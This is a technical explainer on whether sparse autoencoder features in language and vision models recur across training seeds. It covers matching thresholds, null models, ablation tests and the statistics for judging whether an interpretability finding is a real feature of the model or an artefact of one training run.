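A training run can miss meaningful features. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, well above the average of 0.72. The latent's closest match in a second run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on letters inside longer words. Anyone who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

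An SAE's width also affects which features it contains. Leask and colleagues found that a Gemma Scope SAE with 32,768 latents had features that reduced the error of one with 16,384 when added to it, and they found the same pattern on GPT-2. Synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

An SAE's failure to find a concept can be weak evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents some concept. If an SAE would find the concept 75% of the time when the model has it, then failing to find it lowers the probability to 20%. If the concept is rare and an SAE would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%.

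The SAE's reconstruction error may also contain the missing concept. Minder and colleagues replaced the original model's reconstruction error with the chat model's and left the crosscoder's latents unchanged. Over full responses, this brought the predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than replacing all the latents did. Even a carefully labelled list of latents would have left out that part of the difference.

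### What changing a latent can show

Interventions seem to give stronger evidence because they change what the network does, but they do not show that the model itself uses a given direction as a unit. For example, adding a direction to the activations can make a model write about casinos even if the direction depends on the random seed.

In the rotated portrait model, the latent a′ mixes smiling with head turning. Raising a′ by 1 always raises the smile by 0.71 and lowers the head turn by 0.71. Even though this effect is repeatable, a researcher who reported a single "smile-and-turn" factor would be describing an arbitrary axis.

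Switching a latent off has a similar problem because the effect depends on the code. With the earlier dictionary of three directions in a plane, an SAE could encode the activation (2, 1) as either (2, 1, 0) or (1.25, 0, 1.25). Switching off the first latent leaves (0, 1) with the first code and (0.75, 1) with the second. Two SAEs with identical dictionaries could therefore give different estimates of how much the first feature matters for this input.

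The editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used also can't attribute information to a single latent. To change the country that a model associates with Paris, the test replaces a learned selection of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". This selection can include many latents, so success shows only that some combination of them carries the information. A nearly random dictionary can also contain suitable combinations, which may be why it scored 0.73.

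The score is also easy to misread. It averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On Gemma, the frozen SAE's 0.55 is only 0.05 above the 0.5 baseline, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is 0.22 above it.

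### Claims that survive a change of seed

Some claims do not require the latents to be unique. A researcher can say that a latent in a particular SAE fires on percent signs, and check this on new text, without claiming that another run would learn the same latent.

Claims about prediction are also safe. If a probe on an SAE's code identifies spam in new messages, it works whichever equivalent set of latents the SAE learned. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* proposes this kind of test as an alternative to judging interpretations directly. Its probes are trained on scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, or tested on data that differs in kind from the training data. The test must also include methods that use no SAE, because the original activations may predict just as well. Chanin cites the study among work that questions the quality of SAEs compared with supervised methods.

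Claims about a subspace hold across runs as long as each run recovers the same subspace, even if the axes within it differ. In the portrait model, "these two latents together describe the smile and the turn of the head" is true before and after the rotation. Removing the whole plane also has the same effect before and after, but the effect of removing a single latent changes.

Aggregate statistics can be stable across training runs even when individual features are not. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counted the features in an SAE that had a match in every larger dictionary. At the largest width it tested with two seeds, 48.5% of features met this criterion in one run and 48.8% in the other, although only 54.5% of the features in one run matched features in the other. A researcher could therefore report that about half of features persist, but would need more evidence to say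 that a particular feature does.

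## How to test whether a latent is determined by the data

In one of their SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found a latent that fired on common words in legal text, such as disclaimers and court documents. Its automatic explanation scored 0.91. In a second run, its closest counterpart had a similarity of only 0.27 and fired on punctuation and short connecting words. One retrained run is not enough to tell whether the latent reflects the data or the seed, which an analyst would need to know before citing it as evidence that the language model has a feature for legal language. The table lists six tests in the order an analyst might run them.

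| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the same input twice | Sampling noise | Seed dependence, because both encodings use the same weights |
| Count how often the latent fires on new text | Dead latents and latents fitted to a few training examples | Arbitrary directions that fire regularly |
| Retrain and compare directions | Seed dependence in what the latent adds to the reconstruction | Differences in when the latent fires |
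| Compare firing patterns across runs | Seed dependence in when the latent fires | Biases that all the runs share |
| Repeat the comparison with a null model | Agreement that would arise by chance | Any source of agreement that the null model leaves out |
| Remove the latent and its match | Differences in how the two affect the network | Effects on inputs outside the sample |

An ordinary SAE always passes the two-encoding test, so that test matters mainly for VAEs. Counting firings takes a lot of text when a latent rarely fires. If a latent has a one in 10 million chance of firing on each token, independently of the others, the analyst needs about 30 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once.

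The analyst should choose the matching threshold before retraining, because a threshold chosen afterwards can produce almost any answer. In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve differential equations, the researchers wrote their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped record before they trained the test networks.

### How much a few retrained runs can show

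Let p be the latent's reappearance probability. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of n new runs contains a match is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If every new run contains a match, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/n).

| New runs | Highest p if no run has a match | Lowest p if every run has a match |
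|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 95 | 3% | 97% |

A latent that is absent from two other runs could still reappear in most runs. Even 95 comparisons leave some uncertainty about how to label a feature. One with four matches, which Gerasimov and colleagues would call unstable, could have up to a 9% chance of reappearing in another run.

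Selecting the missing features after seeing the results makes the problem worse. If each of 16,384 features had an independent 50% chance of reappearing in each new run, about 4,096 would be absent from both of two new runs.

Two runs can be more informative if we know how often other features reappear. Suppose 80% of features reappear 95% of the time, and the rest reappear 5% of the time. A feature missing from two runs then has a 99% chance of belonging to the rarely reappearing group. But if 75% of features reappear 95% of the time, 15% reappear 5% of the time, and the remaining 10% reappear half the time, that chance falls to 83%.

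The size of the dictionary also affects how likely a latent is to recur across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 91.8% of features matched across seeds in an SAE with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096, and 54.5% with 32,768 latents and twice as many active at a time. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort a language model's reasoning steps. Five runs with different seeds agreed on 93.3% of features on average, or 14 of 15. This is good evidence for the set as a whole, but a claim about one of the 15 still requires checking whether that particular latent recurred across the runs.

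### Why the runs should see the data in different orders

These limits hold only for the kind of randomness that varies between runs. Paulo and Belrose varied only the initial weights, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Brzozowski and Chung found in the published code that Song and colleagues did the same.

Suppose half of all data orders lead an SAE to learn the legal latent, whatever its initial weights, and the other half never do. If 95 runs share one order, either all of them will contain the latent or none will. The analyst will then conclude that the reappearance probability is above 97% or below 3%, although it is 50% across data orders.

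Runs that share a data order can learn similar dictionaries because they all train on the same texts at the same stage. If many court documents come early, while the directions are still changing quickly, they can shift the directions in every dictionary the same way.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained pairs of SAEs, with each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Two pairs had the same initial weights but saw the data in different orders, and six started from different weights. Li estimated how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next, then tried to express one run's estimates in terms of another run's features. Allowing only the features active in the other run lowered the score by 0.38 between runs with different initial weights and by 0.34 between the two that differed in data order. By this measure, data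 order alone changed the active features almost as much as new initial weights did, although Li made only one comparison between runs that differed in data order.

New runs should use new initial weights and a new data order, and should train for as long as the original, because the effects of short training can be mistaken for seed dependence. In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, the share of strict matches was still rising at the largest reduced training budget.

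### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from one run which features would reappear in others. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each of three values of k. They labelled a feature stable if both other runs had a direction whose similarity to it was at least 0.7, and unstable if neither did. They excluded features matched in only one other run and features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

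After 1 billion training tokens, 64% of all latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Dead latents explain part of the drop at k = 256, where 69% of latents never fired, but even among the latents that did fire, only about 16% were stable.

Lim and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to six statistics of each feature to classify it as stable or unstable. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. At k = 64, the AUROC was 0.869 for the six statistics together and 0.610 for firing frequency alone.

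| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss if left out |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding: average similarity to the ten nearest directions in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the feature is switched off | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average activation when the feature fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

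Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear in other runs, and crowding was the best single predictor. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room to rotate the axes. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent, whereas isolated features may be accidents of the initial weights.

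The labels are noisy because each rests on only two other runs. A feature that reappears half the time has a 25% chance of being labeled stable and the same chance of being labeled unstable. With four other runs, each chance falls to 6%. When Lim and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds, the AUROC of crowding rose from 0.812 to 0.857.

An AUROC of 0.869 is high enough for screening features but too low to settle whether a particular feature is stable. If the scores of stable and unstable features follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that is equally accurate for both groups classifies about 79% of features correctly. Because 76% of the labelled features were stable, only about 54% of the features flagged as unstable would actually be unstable.

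The classifier also worked on larger models in the same family. It scored 0.848 on Pythia 160M and 0.816 on Pythia 410M, compared with 0.852 and 0.831 for classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. The classifier measures each statistic in standard deviations from the mean, and Lim and colleagues had first used the means and standard deviations from Pythia 70M. The effect on reconstruction error varies 142 times as much in GPT-2, so it outweighed the other statistics. Switching to GPT-2's own means and standard deviations, which requires no retraining, raised the score to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2's labels.

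The wording of a feature's explanation also hints at whether the feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues showed GPT-5 the explanations of 100 features, labelled 0 or 1, without telling it that 0 meant unstable and 1 meant stable. It then labelled 100 other explanations with 88% accuracy. The test used only the most and least stable features, so features in between would be harder to sort.

### Rotating the other dictionary

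Lim and colleagues computed both crowding and stability from cosine similarities, so crowding might predict stability for purely geometric reasons. To check this, they applied one random rotation to all the directions in the partner run. The rotation preserves the angles between those directions, and therefore how crowded they are, but destroys any correspondence with the first run. No feature then had a match above 0.7, so they labelled the closest pairs as stable, in the same proportion as in the real data. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501).

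An analyst can use the same rotation as a null model for a single latent, by checking how similar its best match is in many randomly rotated dictionaries. *PhysSAE* uses a simpler null model that compares two dictionaries of random directions. Both null models are somewhat lenient, because real features concentrate where the activations vary most, so even unrelated features will be more alike than random ones.

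If a latent shares a small subspace with a few others, the rotation should stay inside that subspace. In the earlier example of four features that form a cross in a plane, this null model gives a match rate of 100% at the 0.7 threshold, so a match between two real runs is not evidence that the data determine the axes.

### Correlating the activations

A crowded region contains several similar directions, so a feature's closest match might be the wrong one. Lim and colleagues therefore correlated each stable feature's activations with those of its match on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 at k = 64 and k = 128. It was at most 0.03 for the second-best match, for the nearest direction in the feature's own dictionary, and for a random feature with a similar firing frequency. When they counted a feature as stable only if its activations correlated at 0.5 or more with those of its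 match in both other runs, the classifier's AUROC was almost unchanged, at 0.872.

A correlation of 0.90 does not rule out an arbitrary axis. In the rotated cross, suppose the activations in the plane follow a bell curve and each feature fires in proportion to the activation's component along its arm. In half of all random rotations, a feature lies within 22.5 degrees of its match. At 22.5 degrees, it would correlate at 0.90 with that match and at about 0.3 with the second-best one. Lim and colleagues' near-zero correlation for second-best matches is therefore better evidence than their 0.90 correlation that they found the same features and not just the same subspace.

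### Removing the latent and its match

Two latents can match in direction and still affect the network differently. Li (2026) tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how the output changed, then repeated this with the latent's match from an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two output changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

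At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as wide. Several null models show that these passes were not due to chance. None of 9,600 pairs passed when the second SAE had frozen random directions, and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the matches. When the second SAE was trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, 1 of 5,120 pairs passed.

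Pairs of latents can match closely and still fail the test. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had similarities above 0.7 for both their directions and their encoder vectors, but 208 of them failed. Li also made copies of each SAE that kept every direction but moved the encoder weights to different latents. All 640 pairs then had a direction similarity of exactly 1, and none passed.

A formula for the error at the edited layer shows why the usual threshold is too loose for this purpose:

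error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall sizes. The error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)², so it can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a direction similarity of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if ρ = 1. If c and ρ are both 0.9, the error is at least 0.34, which is still above 0.25.

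This check takes less compute than the full test and agreed with it on all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In one exception that persisted on new images, the error was 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output, so later layers can amplify a small difference.

The analyst should measure the effect of switching off a feature at the network's output rather than in the next layer's SAE. In attribution-graph experiments, Li found that switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer's SAE in 74–89% of cases. The closest inactive features sit just below the TopK cutoff, so a small change can make one jump from zero to about the cutoff value.

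### When runs agree on an artefact

A latent can reappear in every run without the network using it. An SAE learns whatever helps reconstruct the activations, including information about the input that later layers don't use. Removal is the only one of the six tests that involves those layers.

In synthetic data, dictionaries that agree more across seeds tend to recover the true features better. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained several types of SAE and a new method, which has no encoder and solves for the best sparse code of each input, on 16 synthetic datasets with known features. Agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and at 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. These correlations compare whole dictionaries, so they do not show that any particular reproducible feature is real. Choi and colleagues also caution that agreement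 alone does not establish recovery.

A high direction similarity between seeds can mislead when many of the directions are near-copies of one another. In one of the paper's own tests, on the vision model CLIP, a basic version of the new method scored 0.84, but about three quarters of its 12,288 directions were near-copies of others. The full version had almost no duplicates and scored only 0.78.

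Changing the seed cannot reveal a bias that every run shares. If the sparsity penalty favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for the colour and the shape, every run may learn the combination. A shared starting dictionary, like that of the archetypal SAEs, also makes runs agree, but the analyst can detect this by measuring the distance between runs from the start of training. To test for other biases, the analyst has to change the method, such as the sparsity rule or dictionary size. A feature that still appears after such changes is less likely to be a product of any one choice of method.

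### When a latent does not reappear

A latent that does not reappear in a second run is not necessarily noise. The legal latent had a clear explanation, and the second run may have had no room for it or spread the same information over several latents. A linear probe trained to recognise legal text from the second run's whole code can help to tell these cases apart. If the probe works, the code contains the information in another form.

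Unstable features may still be important. Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking them had little effect on average, but in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, even features trained to preserve the model's predictions changed with the seed.

### When to report a subspace

If several related latents fail to match one by one, the analyst can test whether they span the same subspace in every run. One measure is the share of the squared length of one run's directions that lies inside another run's subspace. If the two subspaces are unrelated and each has k of the model's d dimensions, this share is k/d on average. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that is 0.3% for a plane and about 63% for a subspace of 480 dimensions, roughly the effective rank of the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied. A high share is therefore much stronger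 evidence that the runs agree when the subspace is small.

The removal test must also treat the group as a whole. In the vision experiments, Li tried to reproduce the effect of removing one feature with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the features in the other SAE. At layer 6 of DINOv2, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 of 2,560. The small increase does not rule out a rotation of the axes, because fixed weights cannot undo a rotation. In the portrait example, the rotated latents each mix smiling with head turning. Removing the smile from a photograph with no head turn requires removing both rotated contributions completely, while leaving a photograph with only a head turn unchanged requires removing neither. No single pair of weights does both, so the analyst should remove the whole plane spanned by the two latents.

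If the latents in a group vary from run to run, but their span matches across runs well above chance and removing it has the same effect in each run, the analyst should report the subspace. The analyst can then claim that the latents together carry certain information, without assigning a meaning to each axis. If neither the legal latent nor any small group containing it reappears in other runs, the analyst should limit the claim to the SAE that has it.
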